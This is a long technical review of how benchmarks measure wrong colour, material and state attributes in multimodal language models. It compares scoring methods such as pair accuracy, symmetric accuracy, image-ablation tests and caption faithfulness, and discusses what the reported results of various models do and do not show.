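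Pair accuracy depends on how the errors are distributed across the pairs, so the totals for A and B do not determine it. Suppose the 200 queries form 100 pairs. If A's 15 misses and 35 false alarms are all in different pairs, A gets 50 pairs right. If every miss shares a pair with a false alarm, A gets 65 right. If the errors are independent, the expected figure is 0.85 × 0.65, or about 55%. B has the same range and expected figure.

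Pairs can also consist of one question and two pictures. In a test by He and colleagues, models answer the same question about an original picture and an edited one, where the edit changes the right answer from yes to no or the reverse. The open model mPLUG-Owl-v3 answered 72% of the questions correctly but got both answers right in only 45% of pairs. In the other 55%, it gave the same answer for both pictures.

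*DreamRealm* (2026) still reports pair scores alongside ordinary accuracy for MMVP, a benchmark with 150 pairs. Some tests use larger groups. According to *ESC* (2026), one HallusionBench score gives credit for a figure only if the model answers every question about it correctly. With four yes/no questions, random guessing would get all of them right about 6% of the time, so scores of this type are comparable only if the groups are the same size.

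### Symmetric accuracy and its two theorems

*Automatically Generating Visual Hallucination Test Cases for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) pairs each question with its negation. For example, "Is the jacket leather?" might go with "Is it false that the jacket is leather?" Symmetric accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly.

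Their two theorems concern a model that guesses without understanding the picture or the question. Let p be the probability that it guesses yes, and q the share of original questions whose right answer is yes. A guess is right if both the guess and the right answer are yes, or if both are no:

expected accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = 1 − p + (2p − 1)q

The first theorem follows directly. Unless a guessing model's probability of saying yes, p, is exactly ½, its expected accuracy depends on q, the share of questions whose right answer is yes. A model that guesses yes 90% of the time averages 50% on a balanced test, but 82% on a test where 90% of the right answers are yes.

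The second theorem covers the pair. If the right answer to the original question is yes, the model has to guess yes and then no, which has probability p(1 − p). If the right answer is no, it has to guess no and then yes, which has probability (1 − p)p. These are equal, so the mix drops out:

expected symmetric accuracy = q × p(1 − p) + (1 − q) × (1 − p)p = p(1 − p)

A model that guesses yes 90% of the time scores 0.09 on either test. One that always answers yes scores 0, and one that answers by coin toss scores 0.25.

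The paper calls symmetric accuracy "unbiased", but only in the sense that q does not affect a guesser's score. The proof also assumes that the two guesses are independent, which they probably aren't when a model guesses from its language prior. A model that expects strawberries to be red may answer yes to "Is the strawberry red?" and no to the negated version without using the picture. The second guess is then right whenever the first is, so the model's symmetric accuracy equals its plain accuracy and again depends on the mix of questions.

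Symmetric accuracy also depends on how well a model understands negation. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the negated questions and had four people check 100 pairs from each of three datasets, who found them all correct. But even a correct negation can confuse a model. GPT-4o had the highest symmetric accuracy of seven models on MMVP (0.663), yet on the object questions of POPE its plain accuracy was 0.861 and its symmetric accuracy only 0.425. LLaVA-OneVision had a plain accuracy of 0.889 and a symmetric accuracy of 0.843 on the same questions. It seems unlikely that GPT-4o sees objects only half as well as LLaVA-OneVision. In at least 44% of the pairs, GPT-4o answered the original question correctly but got the negation wrong by giving the same answer again.

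The scores compare as follows on a balanced test. The pair accuracy figures assume independent errors, and the guessing figures are averages over many questions.

| Score | Always yes | Coin toss | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chance-adjusted accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PhD index | 0 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pair accuracy | 0 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
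| Symmetric accuracy | 0 | 0.25 | needs negated questions | needs negated questions |
| d′ | undefined | 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Criterion | undefined | 0 | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| False positive rate | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

### Taking the picture away

All of these corrections use only the model's answers and the answer key. A more direct way to find out whether a score depends on vision is to ask the same questions without the picture. (The grey square that Zhang and colleagues use is a version of this test that compares logits.)

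Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, ran it on seven open models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They used POPE, MME and A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark that also draws on general knowledge. They then restored the pictures but covered three quarters of the area in black. The ranges show the accuracy of the lowest and highest model:

| Benchmark | Full picture | No picture | Three quarters black |
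|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.94–0.98 | 0.50–0.57 | 0.76–0.81 |
| MME | 0.79–0.92 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.66–0.81 |
| A-OKVQA | 0.77–0.90 | 0.38–0.51 | 0.64–0.72 |

Without pictures, the models scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing on POPE and MME, so high scores on those tests require some visual information. A-OKVQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and every model did clearly better than that from the text alone. Lan and colleagues describe the results on all three benchmarks as near chance, which understates the A-OKVQA scores.

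The score without pictures can replace chance in the adjustment formula. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.90 on A-OKVQA with pictures and 0.51 without them. Its adjusted score is 0.87 when the baseline is a chance level of 0.25, and (0.90 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.80 when the baseline is its own score without pictures. The second figure is a better estimate of what the pictures contributed, although it doesn't show which part of a picture the model used.

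With three quarters of each picture blacked out, the models kept roughly 60% to 70% of their lead over chance on POPE. The visible quarter may have contained the object, or enough of a street to make a car a good guess. Lan and colleagues therefore edited the objects themselves, using only questions whose original answer was yes.

First, they blacked out the object's pixels. On POPE, the models still answered yes in 67% to 94% of cases, compared with 93% to 99% for the untouched pictures. This edit leaves the object's outline visible, and a black bicycle shape is still a good clue. Covering the whole rectangle around the object lowered the yes rate to between 44% and 84%.

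Lan and colleagues then replaced the object with an unrelated one, which made "no" the right answer. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) to 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of cases. The researchers conclude that the models use the pictures, but that benchmark accuracy overstates how much the models rely on fine visual detail.

That conclusion fits the evidence for questions about objects, but it may not hold in the same form for attributes. A street makes a car likely but gives little hint of the car's colour, so the surroundings should help less with many attribute questions. But the object's name can be a strong hint by itself, as "strawberry" suggests red. An attribute benchmark therefore needs its own test without images.

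### Right answers without visual grounding

*Behind the Magic, MERLIM* (Villa, León Alcázar and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier benchmark built around the problem that a model's correct answers may not come from the picture. Villa and colleagues used software to remove one object at a time from 4,183 photographs and fill the gap with plausible background, which produced 31,373 edited pictures. They then asked a model the same questions before and after the edit.

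The early model InstructBLIP correctly listed a small tennis racquet in one photograph, but listed it again after the racquet had been edited out. Villa and colleagues call the first answer a "hidden hallucination" because it counts as correct but apparently does not depend on seeing the racquet. Precision (the share of listed objects that were really there) fell by an average of about eight points on the edited pictures for the five models that scored best on it.

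They also asked yes/no questions about relations between objects, some with randomly chosen objects and some with objects chosen to make the question plausible. After the edit, accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points in the random set and by 16 points in the plausible set. Language models with no access to the pictures did worse than the multimodal models on these questions but still beat a random baseline, so some of the answers could be guessed from the wording alone.

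Answering habits had a large effect here too. On the original pictures of the random set, Qwen-VL-Chat scored 92% on the relation questions and 16% on their negated forms. A model that gets a question right and its negation wrong has given the same answer to both, so Qwen-VL-Chat must have done this for at least 76% of the questions. The 92% alone is therefore very weak evidence of how well it saw the relations.

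MERLIM covers objects, relations and counting. An equivalent test for attributes would change the jacket in the image from denim to leather and ask the model about its material again.

The term "hidden hallucination" is stronger than the edit can justify, though. A model that still lists a racquet after its removal did not need the racquet's pixels, but it may have used them in the original picture and relied on the tennis court only when they were gone. When either source of evidence is enough to produce the answer, removing one does not show which the model used before.

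### Single answers and abstentions

The same problem limits every score. Model A's 85 hits and 35 false alarms fit the signal-detection account, in which the evidence varies by degrees and A has a low threshold. They fit an all-or-nothing account equally well. In that account, A knows the answer to half of the queries and guesses yes 70% of the time on the rest. It would get 50 hits from knowledge and 35 from lucky guesses, and it would also produce 35 false alarms. (B would know just as much but guess yes only 30% of the time.)

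The four counts are not enough to tell which of these accounts is right. Even if the second were true, the counts would not show which 35 of the 85 hits were lucky. A score describes a model's behaviour over many questions, and the reason for a single answer cannot be calculated from it. Finding that reason takes an experiment on that case, such as changing the picture or the model's internal activations, and even then, as with the racquet, there can be room for doubt.

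Abstentions cause a different problem, because an answer such as "I can't tell" is neither a hit nor a false alarm. Suppose A abstains on 20 of the negative queries that it used to answer with yes, so its false alarms fall from 35 to 15. If abstentions count as errors, its accuracy stays at 75% and doesn't reflect the improvement. If abstentions are left out, its accuracy rises to 150 out of 180, or 83%, but a model could then get a perfect score by answering one easy question correctly and skipping the rest.

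A possible compromise is the penalty in STEER-ME, which gives one point for a right answer to a yes/no question and takes one away for a wrong answer. If an abstention scores zero, A's average rises from 0.50 to 0.60. A blind guess also scores zero on average, so favouring abstention would take a larger penalty. If each error loses three points, for example, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. The right penalty depends on how much damage a false attribute does compared with no answer.

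Benchmarks score uncertain answers in different ways. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), on spatial reasoning, excludes items whose correct label is "unknown" from its pair accuracy and separately reports how many of them the model recognises. *ESC* notes that HallusionBench accepts an uncertain answer to some questions when the model receives no picture.

He and colleagues wrote 100 questions that cannot be answered from the accompanying pictures, such as whether a piece of white clothing is pure cotton, and had a panel of language models rate how uncertain each reply sounded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 39, although GPT-5 had higher pair accuracy on the answerable questions. The picture supports neither "yes" nor "no" on the cotton question, so a false positive rate would miss the unsupported "no" answers.

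A model may not answer "unknown" even when that option is available. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an answer to the yes/no questions and removed the picture. Six of the seven models never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. But when heavy noise covered the picture, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" about 80% of the time.

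## How are wrong attributes found in a free description?

A model describing a picture selects which objects and attributes to mention, whereas in a yes/no test the tester selects them. The model may leave out a colour that it would have named correctly if asked, or add a material that no tester would have thought to ask about.

*What Is a Good Caption?* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a model's free descriptions disagree with its answers to questions. In its benchmark, CAPability, people checked the recorded colour of one randomly chosen object in each picture. A model then described the picture and separately answered a question about that object's colour. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 72.5% of the questions correctly. Its descriptions gave the right colour for 64.7% of the objects, a wrong colour for 8.8% and no colour for 26.5%.

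In its descriptions, GPT-4o omitted or got wrong 26.6% of the colours that it identified correctly when asked directly. The researchers call this "know but cannot tell". Their figures also imply that, for roughly one object in nine, GPT-4o described the colour correctly but got the direct question wrong. A good score in one format is therefore only a rough guide to performance in the other.

When the seven largest or commercial models in the comparison did mention the object's colour, they were right 86% to 90% of the time.

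### Splitting a description into claims

Most methods for checking a description follow the same steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short factual claims, so that "a blue denim jacket" becomes one claim about colour and one about material. The judge's instructions in *BalCapRL* (2026) include even opinions and side comments, which pass only if they are true and describe something a person could point to in the image.
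2. The checker links each attribute to its object.
3. It compares each pair with people's annotations, with the image, or with both.
4. It counts the false attributes and the omitted ones.

Suppose a photograph shows a man in a blue denim jacket on a green wooden bench, with a closed black umbrella and a leather bag beside him. Annotators list those seven attributes but overlook his brown boots. A model writes, "A man in brown boots and a blue leather jacket sits on a wooden bench next to an open black umbrella."

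| Claim in the description | Annotation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The jacket is blue | Blue | Correct |
| The jacket is leather | Denim | False |
| The bench is wooden | Wooden | Correct |
| The umbrella is black | Black | Correct |
| The umbrella is open | Closed | False |
| The boots are brown | None | Depends on the rule |
| None | The bench is green | Omitted |
| None | The bag is leather | Omitted |

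The second step is needed to catch "leather". The annotations include the word, but only for the bag, so a checker that just compared lists of words would accept it for the jacket.

The boots are harder to score. If every claim without a matching annotation counts as false, three of the six claims are correct (50%). If the checker ignores attributes that the annotators did not list, three of five are correct (60%). If it also uses the photograph, it can accept the brown boots, and four of six are correct (67%).

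*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) takes the last approach. It counts a claim as a hallucination only if the image shows it to be false, so a claim isn't counted just because the human reference doesn't mention it. It also excludes ambiguous claims, which makes the total a deliberately low estimate.

### Faithfulness and coverage

An early benchmark for descriptions, *VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), gives separate scores for accuracy and completeness. GPT-4 extracts the claims and matches them with human annotations:

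faithfulness = claims that match an annotation / all claims in the description

coverage = annotations that the description matches / all annotations

The example caption would score 3/6 for faithfulness and 3/7 for coverage. A vague claim, such as "red clothes" for a red dress, counts towards faithfulness but not coverage.

Averaged over objects, attributes and relations, Emu2 had the highest faithfulness of the ten models (75.0%) and the lowest coverage (8.1%). GPT-4V had the highest coverage (28.0%), but its faithfulness was only 54.6%. Qiu and colleagues concluded that some models gain accuracy by describing less.

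Their attribute results, which cover colour and number, support this only in part. In pictures of people, Emu2 was more faithful than GPT-4V (54.3% against 34.7%) but covered far fewer of the annotations (1.9% against 23.8%). For other objects, GPT-4V scored higher on both faithfulness (78.5% against 66.7%) and coverage (36.3% against 10.4%). A more detailed description therefore does not necessarily contain more errors, although these two sets had only 34 and 27 pictures.

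A short description can easily get a perfect faithfulness score. "A man sits on a wooden bench" contains one attribute claim about the example photograph, which is true. Its faithfulness is 100%, but its coverage is 1/7, or 14%. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) describes the same problem in written explanations of motor races, where a model that states a single safe fact scores 1.0.

CAPability combines precision (the share of mentioned attributes that are right) and recall (the share of all annotated attributes that the description gets right) in an F1 score, their harmonic mean. If the unlisted boots are ignored, the longer caption scores 0.50 and the terse one 0.25. Ranking the longer caption higher is reasonable for a test of thoroughness, but a shop that would rather list no material than a wrong one should prefer the terse caption. A combined score therefore cannot replace the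 count of false attributes.

"Coverage" also has more than one meaning. *CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) counts an annotated attribute as covered even if the description gets it wrong. By this formula, the longer caption covers five of the seven attributes (71%), including the jacket's material and the umbrella's state. On the paper's 300 images, the smallest InternVL3.5 model had slightly higher coverage than the 8B version (48.3% against 46.5%) but lower precision (65.2% against 72.6%).

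The judge in CAPEval sees only the caption and a checklist, not the image, so it doesn't penalize invented attributes that aren't on the checklist, such as the wrong color for a man's boots.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns against using a coverage judge to measure hallucination. Such a judge checks whether a caption mentions a given target, and a "no" means only that the caption left it out. If each "no" were counted as a hallucination, long-winded models would appear to hallucinate less because they mention more things.

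### Checking answers against a scene graph

A detailed answer is hard to judge against a short reference. *Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam et al., ICCV 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly reports "four labradoodle puppies". A language model acting as judge gives the answer a low score because the reference doesn't include the breed.

The PROVE benchmark starts from human-written descriptions that average 136 words. A language model turns each description into a scene graph, which records the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The average graph has about 41 entries.

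GPT-4o uses the graph to write questions and answers, along with a short Python program for each question that looks up the answer in the graph. For "What color are the planes on the concrete?", the program finds the planes and returns "blue and white". The researchers discard a question if its program fails or returns a different answer. After further filtering, about 10,600 questions remain.

The programs check only the questions. To score a model's free answer, a language model extracts its objects, attributes and relations, and software measures how close each one is in meaning to the entries in the reference. This gives two scores:

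- Helpfulness is the share of the correct answer's entries that the model's answer contains, leaving out anything the question already stated.
- Truthfulness is the share of the model's own entries that match the full scene graph or, according to an object-detection model, the image itself.

GPT-4o scored 57.9 for helpfulness and 85.7 for truthfulness. The much older and smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B was less helpful (50.5) but slightly more truthful (87.3). The difference in truthfulness was 2.6 points when the models described something and 1.0 point when they answered a more specific question. Across all 12 models, helpfulness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.1).

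Such small differences in truthfulness are hard to interpret because the scorer makes errors. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.81 for helpfulness but only 0.57 for truthfulness. Three language models used as judges did worse, reaching at most 0.32 for truthfulness. On average, the scorer overestimated truthfulness by 11%, mainly because of the image check. Without that check, it underestimated truthfulness by 15%. All 12 models scored between 82 and 87, so their order could be wrong if the scorer overestimates some models more than others.

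In one printed example, the bricks at the bottom of a wall are grey, but LLaVA-1.5 called them white. GPT-4o did too, but added that the paint had worn off in places, revealing the original grey. LLaVA-1.5's answer scored higher for truthfulness (86.4 against 77.9), although it gave only the wrong colour. "White bricks" and "grey bricks" are close in meaning, so similarity is probably a poor way to catch a false attribute.

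### Finding the wrong words in long captions

A score for the whole description doesn't show which words are wrong. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find those words. It has 1,000 images, 200 from each of five domains: software screenshots, natural scenes, charts, film frames and posters. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the captions, which average more than 200 words. Professional annotators corrected the factual errors while changing as little else as possible, and a comparison of the two versions identified the wrong tokens. Colour, shape and material are three of the ten error types.

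About 63% of the captions contained at least one error. The rate ranged from 26% for natural scenes to 90% for posters. Colour was one of the two main types of error in natural scenes.

The models under test, called detectors here, had to copy out each caption and put tags around the wrong words. Wang and colleagues also made a second version of the test by planting errors in the corrected captions. One model inserted plausible mistakes, and another tried to spot them without seeing the image. Any mistake it caught was removed, and the two models then repeated the process. The table shows the percentage of wrong tokens that six of the detectors found:

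| Detector | Real: colour | Real: shape | Real: material | Planted: colour | Planted: shape | Planted: material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22 | 21 | 37 | 79 | 57 | 67 |
| Seed2.0-pro | 14 | 10 | 46 | 77 | 53 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 21 | 22 | 73 | 62 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 13 | 17 | 72 | 57 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 70 | 57 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

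Every detector found less than a quarter of the real colour errors. The highest precision across all types of real error was 16%, so at least 84% of the words that each detector marked were not annotated as errors.

These detectors did far better on planted errors than on real ones, except for Claude Opus 4.6, which found hardly any of either kind. Colour errors were the easiest of the three categories to find when planted, but five of the six detectors found real material errors more often than real colour errors.

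Wang and colleagues explain the gap this way: a planted error is a small change to an otherwise clean text, while a real one is tied to how the caption was generated. The gap may also arise because a real error has already misled a strong model. Whatever made Gemini 3 Pro misread a colour could easily mislead a detector given the same image.

The planted errors are still useful for comparing detectors, because the detectors ranked in a similar order on the two versions (a rank correlation of 0.86 for overall F1 score). But results on planted errors greatly overstate how many real errors a detector would find.

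These results are a reason for caution about any judge that checks claims by looking at the image, but they do not measure its error rate, because searching 200 words for an unknown number of mistakes is harder than deciding whether one jacket is leather. The real errors also all come from one model. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) instead tests detectors on captions from a range of models, with human labels for the errors.

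### Mistakes written by people

In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (August 2026), Mickus, Savelli and colleagues tried to create test errors that don't depend on any model. Writers produced 400 plausible answers to open questions about pictures, each with a deliberate mistake, and translation into three other languages brought the total to 1,600. The dataset, SHEEP, also contains 18,400 answers from five models. Some of these are a random sample, and Gemma 3 selected the others because it classified them as containing particular types of error. Three people marked the errors in almost every answer.

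Annotators agreed most on whether an answer contained an error when a human had written it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.57 for human-written answers, 0.46 for the answers that Gemma 3 selected and 0.41 for the random sample. Gemma 3 often flagged errors where the annotators found none and missed many errors in the random sample, so a test built from its selections would have both problems.

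Errors from a particular model can also distort a detector's tuning. Mickus and colleagues built a detector from LLaVA-NeXT's internal signals, then adjusted its threshold on answers from different sources. Tuning on human-written answers and those from the other four models raised its F1 score by about 0.04 to 0.08, but tuning on LLaVA-NeXT's own answers lowered it by about 0.01.

Judges compared fairly similarly on human-written answers and on answers from models. Across ten models acting as judges, scores on the human-written answers had correlations of 0.71 to 0.92 with scores on the answers from each of the five models. But the mistakes that people wrote deliberately seem to be easier to classify. Gemma 3 correctly labeled 66% of the human-written answers and only 46% to 57% of the answers from each model. A test made up entirely of human-written mistakes, like one made up of planted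 errors, could therefore make a judge look better than it is.

SHEEP does not score attributes separately. A wrong colour counts as a "mischaracterization", as does a wrong type of object, activity or position. Annotators also often disagreed with the writers about whether a mistake was a mischaracterization or an "invention", the label for something that is not in the picture.

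## Which attributes do models get wrong most often?

Models usually name the main colour of a clearly visible object correctly, and in one test the best of them matched materials almost as well as people did. They have more trouble with states, especially small differences such as whether a door is slightly or fully open. But these findings come from separate tests, whose scores can't be used to rank the attributes. Many broader benchmarks can't be used to rank them either, because they combine attributes into one score, as H-POPE does with colour, material and shape.

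### Colour

Colour questions range from naming the colour of a shirt to reading a number made of coloured dots. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBench*, gave 32 models multiple-choice questions of 11 types. People also answered nine of these types. The models date from early 2025 or before. The scores are in percent, and the "best model" column includes models that the researchers prompted to reason step by step:

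| Task | GPT-4o | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object's colour, or say whether a colour is present | 76.3 | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| Find the object that has a given colour | 80.5 | 89.6 | 90.1 |
| Compare colours | 66.3 | 71.3 | 79.8 |
| Spot camouflaged objects | 70.0 | 77.1 | 83.8 |
| Estimate how much of the picture a colour covers | 38.3 | 58.0 | 59.6 |
| Judge colours in an optical illusion | 50.5 | 50.5 | 63.0 |
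| Count the different colours | 30.4 | 43.1 | 62.0 |
| Count the objects of a given colour | 29.1 | 50.5 | 81.3 |
| Read a number or text made of coloured dots | 58.6 | 66.8 | 94.0 |

The first task comes closest to measuring attribute hallucination, and most models scored above 60% on it. Models trail people most in counting and in reading dot patterns. These tasks combine colour with other skills, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model misidentified a colour. For example, a model can correctly identify the colour of every car in a picture and still miscount the red ones.

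Liang and colleagues describe a score of 58% on the coverage task as only slightly better than guessing. That seems too harsh. The questions have at least three options, so guessing would score at most 33%, and people scored only 60%.

Step-by-step reasoning raised the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash by an average of about 9 points on dot patterns but only 2 points on naming colours. In the naming errors that Liang and colleagues examined, the model had misread the colour at the start, and more reasoning did not correct it.

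**Colour labels on everyday pictures.** *MegaCOIN* (Chiu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o's answers with human labels for the dominant colour of an image's main object. Given the object's name and a list of colours, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 65% of images from CIFAR-10, 48% from Tiny ImageNet and 53% from ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet images are only 32 and 64 pixels wide, respectively, but ImageNet has photographs of normal size. Always answering "brown" would have scored 25% on the ImageNet pictures.

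In some of these errors, the model gives the colour in the object's name. One model called a great white shark white when the shark looked grey, and Chiu and colleagues report similar mistakes with a red fox and a green lizard. Naming the object in the question, without listing any colours, lowered GPT-4o's score on ImageNet from 53% to 46% but raised the score of the open model LLaVA-1.5 from 48% to 52%.

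Other errors may be disagreements about labels. Each of the dataset's 220,000 images has one label for each of three features, but many objects have more than one prominent colour. LLaVA-1.5's score on ImageNet rose from 53% to 62% after training on labels for the other two collections, and part of that gain may come from learning how these annotators choose a dominant colour.

Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, tested the leading commercial models of April 2026 and five open models on computer-generated colour patches. When asked which of two pairs of patches differed more, GPT-5.4 was right 92% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right 88% of the time (guessing would score 50%). There were only 24 questions, so GPT-5.4 got just one more right than each of the other two.

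Models appeared to do much worse at naming colors. Under neutral daylight, no model gave the reference name for more than three of the eight patches. But a formula supplied the reference names, and nearly every model gave a different name for the yellow, purple and brown patches. Since these models came from four companies, the error may be in the reference names.

Yue and colleagues found a clearer failure when they asked models for the colour temperature of the light, which runs from warm to cool. Qwen3-VL-32B gave 5,500 kelvin, a typical value for daylight, for all 27 pictures, although the true values ranged from 2,700 to 10,000. The three commercial models' estimates changed with the light, with average errors of 715 to 1,056 kelvin. GPT-5.4 had the smallest error, but that error doubled when random colours replaced the standard chart that photographers use, so familiarity with the chart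 had probably helped.

### Material

A word such as "metal" covers many surfaces, and annotators may disagree about which word fits. A matching test avoids this problem because the model only has to recognise the same surface again.

Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, used their dataset LAS&T to build a test of this kind. Each test image has four panels, and the model must say whether panel B, C or D shows the same material as panel A. For example, panel A might show a rusty teapot and the other panels a chair, a car and a lamp, only one of which has the same rust. The object, background and lighting can all change between panels, so a model can't rely on the object to find the match.

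These are not ordinary photographs. For the 3D version, software applies a material to a digital object and renders it in realistic light. For the 2D version, it fills a flat outline with a texture cut from a real photograph and puts a different texture behind it. The table shows accuracy, in percent, when both the object (or outline) and the background change:

| | 3D materials | 2D textures |
|---|---|---|
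| GPT-4o | 91 | 88 |
| Grok-2 | 87 | 82 |
| o4-mini | 82 | 88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62 | 64 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 59 | 60 |
| People | 93 | 98 |
| Guessing | 33 | 33 |

Eppel and colleagues conclude that leading models approach human performance on 3D materials but fall well short of it on the simpler 2D textures. On 3D materials, this fits GPT-4o and perhaps Grok-2, but the other models in the table were 11 to 34 points behind people. People also had a clear lead on 2D textures, but five of the seven models did slightly or much better on these than on 3D materials.

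In the 3D scenes, models mainly failed when lighting changed a material's appearance or when two materials looked alike. In the 2D images, they sometimes confused a texture with the one behind it. A network that Eppel and colleagues trained only for matching scored 93% in 3D and 100% in 2D, so the pictures contain the necessary information.

In *AppCon-Bench*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) made the materials harder to tell apart by rendering each of the 15 in nine versions that differ only in how rough and how metallic the surface is. They then tested people and 12 open models, the newest from 2026.

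People asked to choose which of two objects had the same material as a third were right 80% of the time, and Qwen3.8-27B, the best model, was right 77% of the time. Qwen did slightly better than people when the lighting changed (80% against 77%) but worse when the shape changed (74% against 83%). The shapes were mostly spheres with ridges or bumps, and Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues suggest that these artificial shapes may partly explain why Qwen did worse than people when the shape changed.

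A harder version offered six candidates, at most two of them correct. This comes closer to a test of hallucination because a model can report matches that don't exist. Most models chose too many candidates in 40% to 50% of trials, compared with 30% for people. Qwen chose exactly the right set in 11% of trials, compared with 21% for people.

Qwen also tended to call different materials the same. In one task, it judged whether two objects had the same material, then whether they differed in glossiness and in how metallic they looked. Among pairs with different surface properties, Qwen answered "same material" in 39.5% of the cases in which it reported both differences, compared with 14% for people.

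A model can match two leather surfaces without knowing that they are leather, so these scores are weak evidence of how often a model uses the wrong word. *FMMC* (2026) reports that the much older GPT-4V classified materials in the DMS dataset with only 43% accuracy.

### State

In an early study, *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?*, Newman, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models recognised objects far more often than the objects' states. The models chose among ten descriptions of each frame from a set of instructional videos, such as "whole apple" and "sliced apple". A model that chose "sliced apple" for a whole apple got the object right and the state wrong. CLIP identified the object in 92% of images and the state in 61%, and three similar models also had gaps of about 30 points.

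All four models match pictures with captions and do not write answers, so the 30-point drop is not direct evidence about multimodal language models. The scoring also causes part of the drop, because a model can't get the state right without getting the object right. The dataset has 96 states for 44 types of object, or about two each. A model that always recognised the object and guessed its state would therefore score roughly 50%, not far below CLIP's 61%.

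Newman and colleagues also tested three multimodal language models on states, and the models scored between 58% and 77%. The researchers then replaced some of the wrong descriptions with more confusing ones, such as "chocolate that is not melted" for a picture of melted chocolate. The scores fell to between 24% and 66%.

**Consistent answers.** A model can also get a state right by luck or by favouring one answer. Ukai, Kurita and Inoue (2025), in *STATUS Bench*, reduce this risk by asking about the same object in several ways. They selected 404 pairs of frames from first-person videos in which an object changes state, such as a cabinet that is closed in one frame and open in the other. The model has three tasks:

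1. It sees one frame and chooses between "a closed cabinet" and "an open cabinet". It then does the same for the other frame.
2. It reads one of the descriptions and chooses the matching frame. It then does the same for the other description.
3. It sees both frames and chooses the correct description of the change, such as "open the cabinet", from four options.

The strictest score gives credit for a pair only if all five answers are right. Random guessing would get all five right in 1.6% of pairs (0.5⁴ × 0.25). GPT-4o did so in 10.9% of pairs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 6.2%. Of the six open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best with 5.5%, and the others scored between 0.2% and 2%. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

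GPT-4o chose the right description for 64.1% of single frames but got both frames right in only 32.7% of pairs. Each description fits one of the two frames, so a model that gets exactly one frame right has chosen the same description for both. These scores imply that GPT-4o did this in about 63% of pairs (2 × (0.641 − 0.327)). It often described the cabinet as open in both frames or closed in both frames.

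GPT-4o's score also varied with the kind of state. On the strictest score, it got 17% for positional states (such as open or closed), 6% for functional states (such as on or off) and 7% for the rest. The size of the visible difference had an even larger effect, with GPT-4o scoring 16% when the two frames differed significantly and 3% when they differed slightly.

Ukai and colleagues then tested whether the model had lost the difference between the frames or had failed to use it. They compared the probabilities behind its answers and assigned the first description to whichever frame made it more probable. This method got both answers right in 74% of pairs. A model that answers "open" for both frames may therefore still give "open" a higher probability for the frame in which the cabinet is open.

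The new rule always assigns a different description to each frame, so the two answers are either both right or both wrong, and guessing would score 50%, not 25%. The 74% is therefore less dramatic than it looks. It does show that some information about the state reaches the end of the model, but the model ranks the frames in the wrong order in about a quarter of pairs.

STATUS Bench always includes the right answer among the options. *M³-Verse* (2025), which also compares objects before and after a change, replaces the right answer with "No correct option is listed" in 20.6% of its questions.

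### Why the scores do not form a ranking

GPT-4o took part in tests of all three attributes, which makes a ranking tempting:

| Test | Task | GPT-4o | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorBench | Recognise a colour | 76% | 17–33% |
| MegaCOIN (ImageNet) | Choose the main colour from a list | 53% | about 9% |
| LAS&T (3D) | Find the same material | 91% | 33% |
| STATUS Bench | Choose the state in one frame | 64% | 50% |

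By raw accuracy, material is the easiest attribute, and the state score falls between the two colour scores. After adjusting for chance, the STATUS Bench score drops to 0.28, MegaCOIN's becomes about 0.48 and LAS&T's 0.87, so state looks the hardest. However, the two colour tests still give the same model widely different scores.

Much of the remaining difference comes from how closely the wrong options resemble the right one. People scored 93% on LAS&T with three options but only 80% on AppCon-Bench with two, because the materials in AppCon-Bench are much more alike. Similarly, a colour test would be harder if it asked people to tell navy from black, and a state test would be easier if every door were either shut or wide open.

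Label quality also differs. Rendering software records exactly which material it used, but MegaCOIN's labels depend on one person's choice of dominant colour. Even a perfect model would score below 100% if it called a black-and-white dog white and the annotator had chosen black.

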